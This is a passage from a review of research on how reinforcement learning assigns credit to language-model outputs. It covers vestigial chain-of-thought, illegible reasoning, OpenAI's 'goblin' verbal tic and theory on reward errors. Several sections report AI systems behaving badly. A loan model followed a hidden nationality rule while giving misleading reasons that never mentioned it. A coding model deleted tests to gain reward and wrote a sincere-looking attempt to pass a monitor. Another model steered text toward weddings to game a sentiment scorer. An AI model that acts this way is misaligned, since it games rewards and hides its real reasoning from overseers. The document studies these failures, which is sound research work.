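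In one PPO run, 18,460 of the 63,511 tokens in flagged turns (29 percent) had a positive advantage. In one malformed search request, the early tokens gained credit and the later ones lost it. The positive credit continued even as the flagged behaviours became rarer. With GDPO, a relative of GRPO that combines several rewards, the behaviours did not decline steadily and increased again late in training.

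Jian and colleagues call this misguided reinforcement, but a PPO run that was working properly would look the same. If the credit on these tokens were pure noise, about half of them would have positive credit. Only 29 percent did, so most of the flagged tokens were losing credit and the behaviours unsurprisingly became rarer. The habit described in the first section followed the same pattern. The positive credit on the 29 percent does waste some of each correction, which slows learning.

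The C3 method changes only the positive advantages in flagged turns. It reverses their sign and multiplies them by the average probability that the policy gave to the action's tokens, and by a severity of 1 or 0.5. For example, if a token in an exactly repeated search (severity 1) has an advantage of +0.8 and the average probability is 0.9, the new advantage is −0.72. Reversing only the positive values does more than remove noise, because it steadily discourages the flagged behaviour, even when the detector is wrong to treat that behaviour as undesirable.

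Qwen3-8B trained with PPO averaged 47.8 percent on seven sets of factual questions, and C3 raised this to 50.2. With GDPO, C3 raised the average from 48.4 to 49.2. The PPO baseline already used the same detector as C3, subtracting a penalty for the same behaviours at the end of each attempt. A third version, which subtracted the penalty at the turn where the behaviour occurred, averaged 47.1 percent, and query loops became about three times as common as with ordinary PPO. A penalty in the reward also affects other tokens through the critic, which Jian and colleagues designed C3 to avoid.

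The reduction in query loops cannot explain the gain in accuracy. Loops occurred in 0.159 percent of 51,713 test questions under PPO, or about 82, and in 0.064 percent with C3, or about 33. But the largest gain, 11.5 points on the 2WikiMultiHopQA set, corresponds to more than 1,400 questions. PPO had lowered the score on that set from 64.1 percent before reinforcement learning to 56.4, so most of C3's gain came from avoiding this loss, which the flagged behaviours do not explain. With GDPO, C3 lowered the score on the same set. Jian and colleagues calculated their error margins by sampling four sets of answers from each trained model, not by repeating the training, so the margins do not show how much of the difference is due to chance variation between training runs.

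C3 also seemed to make training more stable on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Late in training, the success rate of PPO with penalties at each turn fell from 69.0 to 11.2 percent, while that of PPO with C3 fell only from 66.2 to 60.8 percent. In the run that collapsed, the agent wrote longer and longer reasoning in its final turn until it ran out of space. Invalid actions and searches stayed about as frequent, so the collapse did not involve an increase in the behaviours that C3 targets.

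### Letting the model find its own errors

*My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses two limits of GRPO. GRPO gets no training signal from groups in which every attempt has the same outcome, and in mixed groups it assigns the same blame to every step of a failed attempt. On ALFWorld, where an agent does household tasks through text commands in up to 30 steps, 59 to 64 percent of the training groups had a single outcome.

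The FAULT method has the model diagnose each of its finished attempts, knowing whether the attempt succeeded. For each error, the model names a type from a fixed list, the step where it happened and an exact quote from that step. A program discards any error whose quote does not match the step. The method then gives each type of error a weight by comparing attempts at the same task and estimating how strongly that error is associated with failure. It divides each attempt's total penalty among the steps with errors, in proportion to the weights of those errors. The total is always smaller than the difference in reward between success and failure.

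Suppose an attempt of ten steps contains two errors, one with a penalty of 1 and the other with a penalty of 0.4. The method adds the penalties and divides by the number of steps, which gives (1 + 0.4)/10 = 0.14 before scaling by a factor that sets the overall strength. The step with the larger error loses 0.10, the step with the smaller error loses 0.04, and the other eight lose nothing. Under GRPO, if the attempt failed in a group with both successes and failures, all ten steps would lose the same amount.

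| Measurement on ALFWorld | GRPO | GiGPO | FAULT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with a usable learning signal | 41 percent | 72 percent | 95 percent |
| Failed attempts where the most penalised step was the decisive error | not reported | 21 of 300 | 82 of 300 |
| Success on 134 new tasks | 71.6 percent | 80.6 percent | 91.0 percent |

GiGPO, the method in the middle column, assigns credit to each step by comparing attempts that passed through the same situation. All three runs started from a model that had learned to diagnose errors by imitating a stronger model. That preparation alone raised GRPO's score on the new tasks from 49.3 to 71.6 percent.

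To locate the decisive errors, Zhu and colleagues asked an independent language model to mark the earliest step in each failed attempt whose correction would most likely have led to success. They ranked the steps by the penalty each method gave them and scored the method by one divided by the rank of the marked step, allowing an error of one step. FAULT averaged 0.494, GiGPO 0.303 and a random ranking 0.266. FAULT is much better than the alternatives at penalising the decisive step, but its heaviest penalty still misses that step in nearly three quarters of the failures.

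The diagnoses are also unreliable by Zhu and colleagues' own standards. Before reinforcement learning, the model located the main error to within two steps in 48 percent of cases, against a target of 60 percent. It used error types outside the list 31 percent of the time, against a limit of 10 percent. That rate fell to 16 percent by the end of training, though only one run was checked. The quote check confirms that the quoted text exists but not that it was a mistake.

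An error that often accompanies failure may not have caused it. An agent may search the same places again because it is lost, and the decision that got it lost may have come much earlier. The method would still penalize the repeated searches, because they often occur in failed attempts. As with COCOA's backward-looking model, a consistent mistake about causes does not average out.

Using more groups also has a drawback. GRPO ignores groups whose attempts all have the same outcome, so those groups cause no drift. FAULT draws credit from nearly all of them and penalised 62 percent of the successful attempts. When its diagnosis is right, the agent learns to drop wasted steps, and attempts did become shorter, averaging 12 steps late in training against about 22 with GRPO. But a wrong diagnosis leads FAULT to wrongly penalise steps that GRPO would have left alone.

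The benefit was larger on longer tasks. With the four-billion-parameter model, FAULT beat GiGPO from the same starting point by 10.4 points on ALFWorld, which allows 30 steps, and by 5 points in the average task score on WebShop, which allows 15. On question answering with at most four steps, FAULT scored 2.7 points lower than GiGPO and 1.9 points lower than GRPO. Zhu and colleagues suggest that in such short attempts the final verdict already comes soon after the mistake.

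They also compared the full method with simpler versions, but several of these differed from it in more than one way and came from earlier runs. Keeping the prices fixed throughout training gave 89.6 percent on ALFWorld instead of 91.0, a difference of about two tasks out of 134.

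## Reasoning text that was rewarded but does no work, 2025 and 2026

A language model trained on outcome rewards usually writes out its reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it answers. When the answer is right, GRPO credits the whole chain of thought, including any text that had no influence on the answer.

Biddulph (2025), in *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, argued that many of the patterns in these chains of thought are leftovers of training, like vestigial organs. An update makes whatever text came with a high reward more likely. Early in training, a passage may precede right answers because it helps the model reach them, or only because it happened to be there. The model may later learn to get the answer straight from the question, which makes the passage useless. Training still doesn't remove it, because the model gets the same reward with or without it. Biddulph had originally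 expected reinforcement learning to strip a chain of thought down to what the model needs. He was fairly confident in the general picture, but said that parts of it could well be wrong.

Reasoning text is a superstitious habit in the strict sense only if it never helped. If it helped at first, it is more like the key pecking that some pigeons continued after their food no longer depended on it.

### A hidden rule about loans

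Biddulph's main example came from *Do models say what they learn?* (2025), in which Arditi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with seven billion parameters, to act as a loan officer. Each application gave the person's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. The instructions told the model to judge whether the applicant would repay, write out its analysis and then approve or reject the loan. But the reward followed a rule that the instructions did not mention: approve every Canadian and reject every American. Matching the rule earned up to 2 points, and a properly formatted, valid answer earned up to 1 more.

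The model learned the rule within about 150 steps of GRPO. On 2,000 new applications, its recommendations matched the rule 99.5 percent of the time, but it never gave nationality as a reason. It used the word "Canadian" or "American" in 43.9 percent of its responses, compared with 42.8 percent before training, and usually only in an opening summary of the application.

The model's stated reasons did shift to fit the verdict. Two test applications, identical except for nationality, came from a 65-year-old administrator who spent $1,090 a year more than he earned. For the Canadian, the model wrote that the deficit was no major concern, but for the American it described the same deficit as a sign of financial strain and a high risk of default.

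Arditi and colleagues then tried rules based on gender, age, education, occupation and net income. For each rule, they measured the correlation before training between using the relevant attribute in the reasoning and answering correctly. Training tended to make the model use the attribute more often in its reasoning when this correlation was positive, and less often when it was negative.

The formula for a single habit predicts this, since the average push has the same sign as d, the average reward with the habit minus the average reward without it. Biddulph illustrated the two signs of d with net income. An untrained model that discusses an applicant's net income nearly always treats a high one as good. If the hidden rule is to approve people with a positive net income, this discussion leads to right answers and training strengthens it. If the rule is to approve people with a negative net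 income, the same discussion leads to wrong answers. Responses that ignore income, or dwell on a master's degree instead, do better, so training favours reasoning that leaves out the attribute the reward depends on.

The credit in these cases is only partly accidental, since mentions of income did affect the answers at first. The text becomes a leftover because d, the reward gap between responses that mention an attribute and those that don't, shrinks as the model learns the rule. Once every response is right, whatever its reasoning, d is zero. Suppose half of the responses mention an attribute and earn 0.2 more than the others, and this gap closes steadily over 150 updates. At a step size of 0.1, mentions rise from 50 to about 59 percent and stop there. The changes that Arditi and colleagues saw were mostly modest too, though mentions of gender rose from about 75 to 98 percent when gender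 was the hidden rule.

After that, little would cause the text even to drift, because the reward hardly varies. If each sampled response matches the rule 99.5 percent of the time, about 96 percent of groups of eight contain no failure, and GRPO learns nothing from those groups. The training settings also seem to have included a KL penalty, which tends to preserve earlier behaviour.

Arditi and colleagues call their work preliminary. They used one model, whose earlier training may have discouraged it from citing nationality or gender, and they used another language model to judge whether a response relied on an attribute or only mentioned it.

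### Answering without the reasoning

If the reasoning is a leftover, the trained model should do about as well without it. Arditi tested this at Biddulph's suggestion by forcing the loan model to begin its response with the recommendation.

| Condition | Recommendations that match the rule |
|---|---|
| Reasoning first, as in training | 99.5 percent |
| Recommendation at once, original instructions | 73.6 percent |
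| Recommendation at once, instructions that no longer ask for reasoning | 81.3 percent |

Biddulph concluded that the reasoning was vestigial, since the model could do without it most of the time. He attributed the drop to unfamiliarity, because the model had never had to answer immediately during training. This must explain some of the drop, since rewording the instructions alone recovered nearly 8 points.

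But half of the applicants are Canadian, so a coin toss would match the rule 50 percent of the time. If the model guessed whenever it didn't apply the rule, it applied the rule in about 47 percent of cases under the original instructions and 63 percent under the new ones. Both figures are well below what "most of the time" suggests. They don't show whether the remaining gap comes from unfamiliarity or from reasoning that contributed to the answers.

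Another test from the same project suggests that the reasoning does affect the recommendation. Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 responses whose reasoning never mentioned nationality, switched the nationality in the application, kept the old reasoning and had the model recommend again. If the reasoning had not mattered, the recommendation should have followed the new nationality. About 85 percent of the recommendations stayed the same.

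Nationality therefore seems to affect the loan model's recommendation in two ways. The model can go straight from the application to the verdict, and it can also write reasoning that leans one way and then follow that reasoning. Normally the two agree. When the test made them conflict, the recommendation usually followed the text, so the text influences the verdict even though the reasons it gives are misleading. In a follow-up, the model could add to the old reasoning before it made a recommendation, and 75 percent of the recommendations stayed the same. When the model received only the first half of the reasoning and wrote the rest itself, 37 percent stayed the same.

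One reader of the post objected that this reliance on the text is fragile. The text and the nationality never disagree in training, so the model has no reason to learn which to trust. The reader expected that with longer training or more noise, the model would look only at the nationality, which is the more reliable guide. The reader may be right, but the model would then stop depending on the text while continuing to write it. More training would make the reasoning more vestigial, and it would persist as other neutral habits do, because writing it does not lower the reward. The reader proposed swapping the reasoning between matched Canadian and American applications during training, so that the text stops being a reliable guide, to see whether the model learns to ignore it while still writing it.

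### Forty tasks with and without reasoning

One loan task with a one-word rule is a narrow basis for a general claim. In the ICML paper *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that a program can check. They measured the reasoning in two ways.

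The first measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), captures how much the answer depends on the text. It cuts the chain of thought after each token in turn and makes the model answer at once. Let p_k be the probability that the model then gives its original answer, and let T be the length of the chain, so that p_T is the probability with the whole chain in place. Then

CIR = (1/T) × [JS(p_1, p_T) + JS(p_2, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)]

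JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. On a question with four options, a model might give its final answer a probability of 0.25 up to some point in the text and 1 afterwards. With base-2 logarithms, each token before that point contributes about 0.55, so CIR is 0.27 if the point comes halfway through and only 0.05 if it comes after the first tenth. If the model was certain as soon as it had read the question, CIR is 0. A low score can therefore also mean that a model finished the work early and went on writing.

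The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), measures whether a reader could follow the text. Yu and colleagues deleted the answer from the chain and gave the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if its two answers match and 0 otherwise. A chain can score badly because it never restates the numbers in the question, so SR is weak evidence of whether the model itself used the text.

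Training raised accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. The model tended to keep writing useful reasoning on tasks where it had done so before training. The rank correlation between starting and final values was 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR.

Yu and colleagues trained a second set of models to answer directly, to find out whether the tasks needed reasoning. On the tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, the models trained to reason finished about 5 points less accurate on average than the direct models, but on the other tasks they finished 18 points more accurate. This comparison avoids the problem with the forced-answer test because the direct models had practised answering at once. Unfamiliarity with being cut short can't explain the low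 CIR scores, because it should make a model do worse when cut short, which would make its text look more important than it is.

These results support Biddulph's claim that a model can learn a task while its reasoning does little, but they give less support to the idea that the idle text stays. Across the tasks, the chains that mattered least tended to be short. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, CIR and text length had a correlation of 0.7. On futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, Llama-3.2-3B ended up writing only "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its instructions. The reward did not favour short text, so something else must have shortened the chains. Long idle text may slightly reduce the reward, for example if it sometimes runs into the length limit before the answer. The placeholder is idle text that did stay, presumably because the response format called for something in that position.

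On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the same kind of training had the opposite effect. CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose from 11 to 56 percent. Idle reasoning thus seems most likely when a model can learn to answer directly, as with the loan rule and many of the puzzles. When it can't, rewarding right answers also strengthens the reasoning that leads to them.

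Some of the reasoning also does no work because the model was not sampling any good enough to be worth reinforcing. Yu and colleagues picked eight tasks with scores near zero and first trained the model to imitate worked solutions from a stronger model, o3-mini. Training on 64 examples before the reinforcement learning raised final CIR from about 0.05 to about 0.4 and SR from below 0.1 to about 0.65. Accuracy levelled off at around 30 percent with no examples and reached 50 to 63 percent with larger numbers of examples.

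Adding CIR or SR to the reward, without any examples, also raised both measures and left accuracy about the same. Since accuracy did not improve, the extra reward probably made the model use its reasoning text for a computation it could already do without the text.

### Whether a length penalty would remove it

One reader commented on Biddulph's post with a guess that useless reasoning would mostly disappear if developers penalised length, rewarded only outcomes and tested the model on familiar inputs. The reader pointed out that several of Biddulph's examples fail one of these conditions. In one, an OpenAI experiment, a model could earn its reward on programming problems by deleting the tests, and a monitor penalised it for mentioning such plans. The model learned to write a long, apparently sincere attempt at the problem before deleting the tests. Biddulph read the attempt as a leftover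 from the stage when the model still needed it, but the monitor's penalties had also shaped the text.

Biddulph agreed that a length penalty would probably work. Idle tokens that were neutral would then lower the reward, by 0.1 for 200 tokens at a penalty of 0.0005 each. That is enough for training to gradually reduce the habit if the model sometimes leaves those tokens out. He worried that the penalty would also teach a model to pack hidden meaning into fewer words.

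*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, from a research programme's autumn 2025 round, tried to produce such compressed reasoning and failed. It used a seven-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The reward on maths problems depended on whether the answer was right and how close the response came to a set number of tokens. After short training with a budget of 10 tokens, the model cut its responses to about 270, and its accuracy was only about 2 points lower than with a budget of 500. With a budget of 50 tokens and around 30,000 examples, the model mostly stopped calculating. In one response it repeated the same wrong answer three times and hit the budget exactly.

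The length target created those repeated sentences, which are idle text. The budget of 500 had a similar effect, as the model sometimes invented a second problem to fill the space. A commenter on the same post described a related case with a small Qwen model that forecast events. Its reasoning got shorter during training when there was no length rule. Rewarding it for staying near 1,000 tokens made the language strange, and a higher target turned it into nonsense. A plain penalty on length might well remove idle reasoning, but a target that also punishes short responses rewards the model for writing it, which is a systematic reward error.

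### Reasoning that nobody can read

Some reasoning text seems to do no work because it makes no sense. In 2025, Arun Jose tested 14 models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The ten reasoning models were DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Zero, QwQ and Qwen3-235B from the Qwen family, and six Claude models from Anthropic. The other four were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models distilled from R1. A language model graded how hard each chain of thought was to read.

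In Jose's tests, every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible reasoning, then returned to normal language for its answer. The reasoning usually started out clear and was much more likely to be illegible in its later parts. Jose thought reinforcement learning was the likely cause, because DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, almost never wrote this way.

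He considered three explanations for the odd text. It could be a meaningless side effect of unstable training. It could be a hidden language in which the model reasons more efficiently. Or it could be vestigial in a slightly different sense from Biddulph's, with tokens that carry no reasoning but still help. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so even an empty token gives it more computation to use.

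To test whether the odd text mattered, Jose cut QwQ's chains where they became illegible and made the model answer from what was left. Wrong answers rose by 36 percent. But across 100 responses to each question, legibility barely correlated with correctness (0.061). Jose took the first result as evidence that the text was not a meaningless side effect, and the second as evidence that it was not a superior hidden language. He favoured the vestigial explanation.

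The cutting test is weaker evidence that the illegible text helped than it seems, because it removed everything after the first illegible stretch, including any clear reasoning that followed. Cutting a solution short would produce more wrong answers even if the illegible text had no effect. Jose got similar results when he located the cut more precisely, in 500-character pieces, but he still removed the rest of the chain.

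The finding about R1 has since failed to replicate. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the writer nostalgebraist suspected that the company running R1 for Jose had set it up badly. He repeated the test with the same code on another company's servers, using 100 questions and three responses to each.

| DeepSeek-R1 | Servers in Jose's study | Other servers |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
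| Responses scoring 7 or more | 20.3 percent | none |
| Right answers | 36.6 percent | 40.5 percent |
| Wrong answers | 40.3 percent | 28.8 percent |

R1 had been wrong 78 percent of the time on the questions where it had originally been least legible, compared with 48 percent on the other servers. Jose accepted that faulty servers had contaminated his results and that his paper did not properly support some of its claims. He still thought the QwQ tests were informative because he believed the Qwen models were less sensitive to the choice of server, but he was not confident of this.

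So most of R1's gibberish was neither a habit reinforced by accident nor a secret code. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* contrasts R1 with OpenAI's o3, whose reasoning on the same questions soon turns into strings of odd but recurring words.

In a controlled experiment, the legibility project described above also produced such text on purpose. It trained a small model distilled from R1 at a high sampling temperature, which makes word choice more random, and added a reward for randomness. Nonsense words spread through the model's responses to school-level maths problems while its accuracy held steady or improved. Clear reasoning remained between the nonsense words, and the model seemed to ignore them. On a larger set of problems, a model trained at the high temperature without the extra reward still wrote some nonsense when tested at the normal temperature.

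Accidental credit may have helped to keep those words, since they accompanied right answers, but it probably doesn't explain why those particular words appeared. Several of them, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in independent runs with different random seeds. As with the pigeons that all stepped along the wall, this suggests a cause the learners already shared, in this case the starting model.

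### Telling idle text from useful text

Legibility is a poor test of whether reasoning text contributes to a model's answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) grades legibility separately from coverage, which is whether a chain contains all the reasoning the model needed. A chain in a foreign language can score zero for legibility and full marks for coverage. Conversely, the loan model's reasoning was readable but left out the factor that decided the outcome.

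Deleting the text and measuring accuracy doesn't settle the question either, because the model then has to work from unfamiliar input. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes a better experiment, which it credits to Fabien Roger. Two fresh copies of the original model are trained to imitate the trained model's responses, one on the responses as they are and the other on the same responses with the odd text deleted. Each copy is tested on the kind of text it learned from, so neither faces unfamiliar input. If they are equally accurate, the odd text was not needed.

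Training a third copy on responses that replace the odd text with neutral filler of the same length would show whether the model needs the text's content or only the extra rounds of computation.

| What the odd text does | Copy trained with it deleted | Copy trained with filler in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No loss of accuracy | No loss of accuracy |
| Gives the model more rounds of computation | Loses accuracy | No loss of accuracy |
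| Carries part of the reasoning | Loses accuracy | Loses accuracy |

The experiment shows whether a model needs the text to do the task, not whether the trained model used it. It would probably show that the loan model doesn't need its reasoning, because a fresh copy could easily learn to go by nationality alone. Yet in the switching test, the trained model followed its own text 85 percent of the time. To also test whether a trained model used the text, an experimenter would have to edit the text in that model's own responses, as Arditi and colleagues did, and check whether the answer changes.

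## A verbal habit in deployed models: OpenAI's goblins, 2025 and 2026

In late 2025, ChatGPT started mentioning goblins more often. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for both words to be included in the check. Since the launch, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent. The words mostly appeared in metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists examples reported by users, including one in which ChatGPT called ovens "filthy little goblins".

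OpenAI did not find this alarming, but mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4 in early 2026. This time the company looked at which users were seeing them. Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin". Per response, Nerdy used the word about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT.

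Nerdy's system prompt can explain some of that gap without any training. These standing instructions, which the model receives before the conversation starts, told it to use language playfully and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. But the word also seemed to become more frequent from one release to the next, and OpenAI suspected that its personality training was responsible.

### Scoring answers with and without the word

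To test this, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs that the models had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, Codex compared the reward scores of outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores of outputs that did not. The signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2 percent of the datasets.

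This comparison estimates d, the reward gap that sets the direction of the average update. Matching the outputs by task is essential. Suppose goblins appear mostly in fantasy stories, and stories average a reward of 0.8 and emails 0.5. Across all outputs, those that mention goblins would have a higher average reward even if the word made no difference to any story's score.

The same audit works for any feature that a program can detect, such as a stock phrase or a closing question. If a habit grew through accidental credit alone, the feature should raise the score in about half of the datasets and lower it in the other half, and fresh outputs should show no consistent difference. OpenAI's figure of 76.2 percent is well above half, although the company gives neither the number of datasets nor the size of the difference. It would take at least 21 datasets, 16 of them positive, to produce that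 figure, and 21 flips of a fair coin give 16 or more heads about 1.3 percent of the time. That would be modest evidence for a signal picked out because it looked unusual. But Nerdy had already stood out in the user data, and the same personality is unlikely to have stood out twice by chance.

The reward consistently favoured the words, so the goblins resulted from systematic reward error rather than noise. They still partly resemble a superstition, because OpenAI wanted playful answers and the creatures were an incidental feature of the answers it rewarded.

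The audit does not show whether the signal rewarded the word itself, because answers with a goblin may also have had better jokes. OpenAI does not report testing this, which could be done by replacing the creature with an ordinary noun and scoring the otherwise unchanged answer again. A lower score would mean that the signal was at least partly rewarding the word. An unchanged score would mean that the signal was rewarding playfulness, as intended, and that the update had credited the goblin along with everything else in the answer.

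It also does not explain why the signal favoured creatures. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* collects some guesses from the days after the story broke. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that models trying to write well overuse one or two tricks, and that a couple of human raters had probably loved goblin imagery and training had exaggerated their influence. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, hoped that the raters just loved goblins. Nobody outside OpenAI could check either guess.

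### Spread to the other personalities

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but the habit spread beyond that prompt. OpenAI found that mentions of the creatures grew during training by nearly the same proportion with the prompt and without it.

A habit that depends on one parameter shared by both situations would behave this way. If training under the Nerdy prompt raises the log-odds of the word by δ, it multiplies the odds by e^δ everywhere, and for a rare word the odds and the probability are almost equal. If the odds tripled, a word that appears in 2 percent of Nerdy answers and 0.03 percent of the others would go to about 6 percent and 0.09 percent. The second increase is only about 0.06 percentage points, but it applies to 97.5 percent of what ChatGPT writes.

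The habit could also spread through the reuse of the model's own writing as training data. AI companies often include a model's outputs in the data for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. OpenAI searched the examples it had used for GPT-5.5 and found many containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, which it classed as tics too, but it judged most mentions of frogs to be legitimate.

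Imitation alone would keep a word at its existing rate, but it amplifies the word if outputs that contain it are more likely to become examples. Suppose 1 percent of outputs mention a goblin, and these are one and a half times as likely as the others to become examples for the next model. That model will then mention goblins in about 1.5 percent of its outputs, and after five rounds the figure will be about 7 percent. OpenAI does not say how it chose the examples or how much they contributed.

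In *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, Bogdanovici lists other gaps in the published figures. They include no absolute rates, margins of error or breakdown by type of task. They also do not separate the effects of the prompt, the reward signal, the reused examples, and users who copied the model's style in their replies.

### After OpenAI retired the personality

After OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. This drop is poor evidence that the habit had faded, because Nerdy had accounted for two thirds of the goblin mentions, and removing it would have cut them by about that much even if the model had not changed.

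GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. OpenAI had started training it before finding the cause. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tried the model in Codex, and the company added an instruction not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Users found the instruction within days of the release. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who reasoned that such prompts are usually as short as possible, so the model would presumably talk about goblins a lot without the instruction.

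The instruction suppresses the words but leaves the model's weights unchanged, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without it. Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, had never used the instruction. In a comment reproduced in *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, Arena said that its plot of creature words across GPT models showed GPT-5.5 without that restriction.

For later models, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. Removing the signal alone would not have been enough, because a habit that is neither rewarded nor penalised stays at roughly the rate it has already reached. Filtering reduces the habit further by giving a new model fewer examples to imitate.

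Bogdanovici expects a model without goblins to find another stylistic marker. That seems plausible if OpenAI replaces the old signal with a similar one, because the company has not said what made the old one favour creatures. Its account, dated 29 April 2026, gives no counts for any model trained after these changes, so it does not show whether the habit has gone. Mother Jones reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, joked that GPT-6 would have "extra goblins".

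### Weddings, gibberish and "nuanced"

A quirk in the reward can do far more damage when nothing else restrains the model. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells an incident from Paul Christiano's time at OpenAI, when his team trained a GPT model too hard on scores from another model, which rated text for positive sentiment. Descriptions of wedding parties scored unusually well, and the GPT model learned to steer its text towards a wedding whatever the prompt.

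A case closer to true accidental credit appears in the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a small reasoning model whose chains of thought sometimes contained a random token unrelated to the text before it. The model mostly continued as if the token were not there. The developers think that these tokens probably reinforced themselves because some of the responses that contained them earned rewards. But some responses with gibberish will also have failed, and those would have weakened the habit. The audit that OpenAI used could show whether the tokens spread because of rewards. If responses with gibberish score no better than clean responses to the same problem, any spread is drift. But the gibberish is hard to detect. The developers looked for rare tokens to which the model had given an extremely low probability, and found this method too unreliable to use for withholding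 rewards.

Chatbots' fondness for words like "delve" and "intricate" is a more familiar example. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for its source in preference training, where people compare pairs of responses and the model learns to write more like the ones they chose. They gave two versions of Llama 3.2-3B the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and had them write the rest. The version without preference training used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the version with it used the word 51.4 times. For "underscore" the figures were 4.3 and 124.9. The second version had also had other kinds of training, so the counts alone do not show that preference training caused the difference.

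Juzek and Ward therefore, in effect, ran the paired audit with people in place of a reward signal. They made 30 pairs of abstracts. The two abstracts in each pair had the same content and nearly the same length, but one was full of the suspect words and the other had few. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries. In the 4,039 ratings that passed quality checks, people preferred the abstract with more of the suspect words 52.4 percent of the time.

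Juzek and Ward call this highly significant, but their main test treats every rating as independent, although each person gave as many as 20. Their second analysis allows for differences between people and between pairs, but it compares the share with zero instead of one half. Its implied standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4 percent is only one and a half standard errors above an even split, a difference that chance could produce. When the wordier abstract contained "nuanced", the word whose use had grown most, people chose that abstract only 46.6 percent of the time. Juzek and Ward suspect that readers had learned to notice the word.

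If the preference is real, even a slight one could make a habit much more common. Under a KL penalty of strength β, which keeps a policy near its starting point, a habit that raises the reward by d ends up with log-odds d/β higher than before. If d is 0.048, the difference between 52.4 and 47.6 percent, and β is 0.01, the log-odds rise by 4.8 and a rare habit becomes about 120 times as common. "Nuanced" became about 84 times as common. Llama's preference training used a different method, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale.

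*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) makes a similar case about a whole construction, the emphatic self-correction in which a writer rejects one phrase for a stronger one. It argues that preference training is probably the decisive source, but the argument is by analogy with single words.

### Which wrong rewards do harm

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) worked out how different errors in a reward affect training. They compared a true reward, which captures what the developer wants, with the imperfect one used in training. They calculated the exact average update for a single prompt, so their analysis leaves out the effects of chance.

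In their model, each possible answer y has a list of features φ(y), and weights shared by all the answers turn the features into a logit. The logit of y changes at the rate

π(y) × A(y) × φ(y)·φ(y) + the sum over all other answers z of π(z) × A(z) × φ(z)·φ(y)

where π is an answer's probability, A is its advantage, and the dot product φ(z)·φ(y) measures how similar two answers' features are. The first term is the credit that y earns itself, and it is tiny if the model rarely gives that answer. The second is credit from other answers. It suggests how a rare goblin could have spread, since each rewarded answer in a similar playful style would have made the goblin answer a little more likely too.

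Two kinds of error are mostly harmless. If an answer wrongly receives a reward below the policy's starting average, the policy moves away from it, which does little harm unless it was the best answer. An error on an answer that the model almost never gives also has little effect, though the proof guarantees this only for a limited time. For the guarantee to cover longer training, the answer has to be exponentially rarer.

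A reward error can even speed up learning. Suppose a policy gives the best answer 1 percent of the time, a mediocre one 20 percent of the time and bad ones otherwise. The rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1, as in one of Shang and colleagues' simulations, so the average reward is −0.62. If the answers share no features, the logit of the best answer rises by 0.01 × 1.62 ≈ 0.016 times the step size, and that of the mediocre answer by 0.2 × 1.42 ≈ 0.28 times. The policy therefore comes to favour the mediocre answer and takes a long time to leave it. If the mediocre answer is wrongly given a reward of −1, only the best answer beats the average, and the policy moves straight to it. Shang and colleagues proved that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best answer starts out rare enough.

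They saw a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two formatting rules at once. If the model already followed one rule much more often than the other, giving half a point for each could teach it only the easier rule, while rewarding it only when it satisfied both could teach it both. For some other pairs of rules, half points succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

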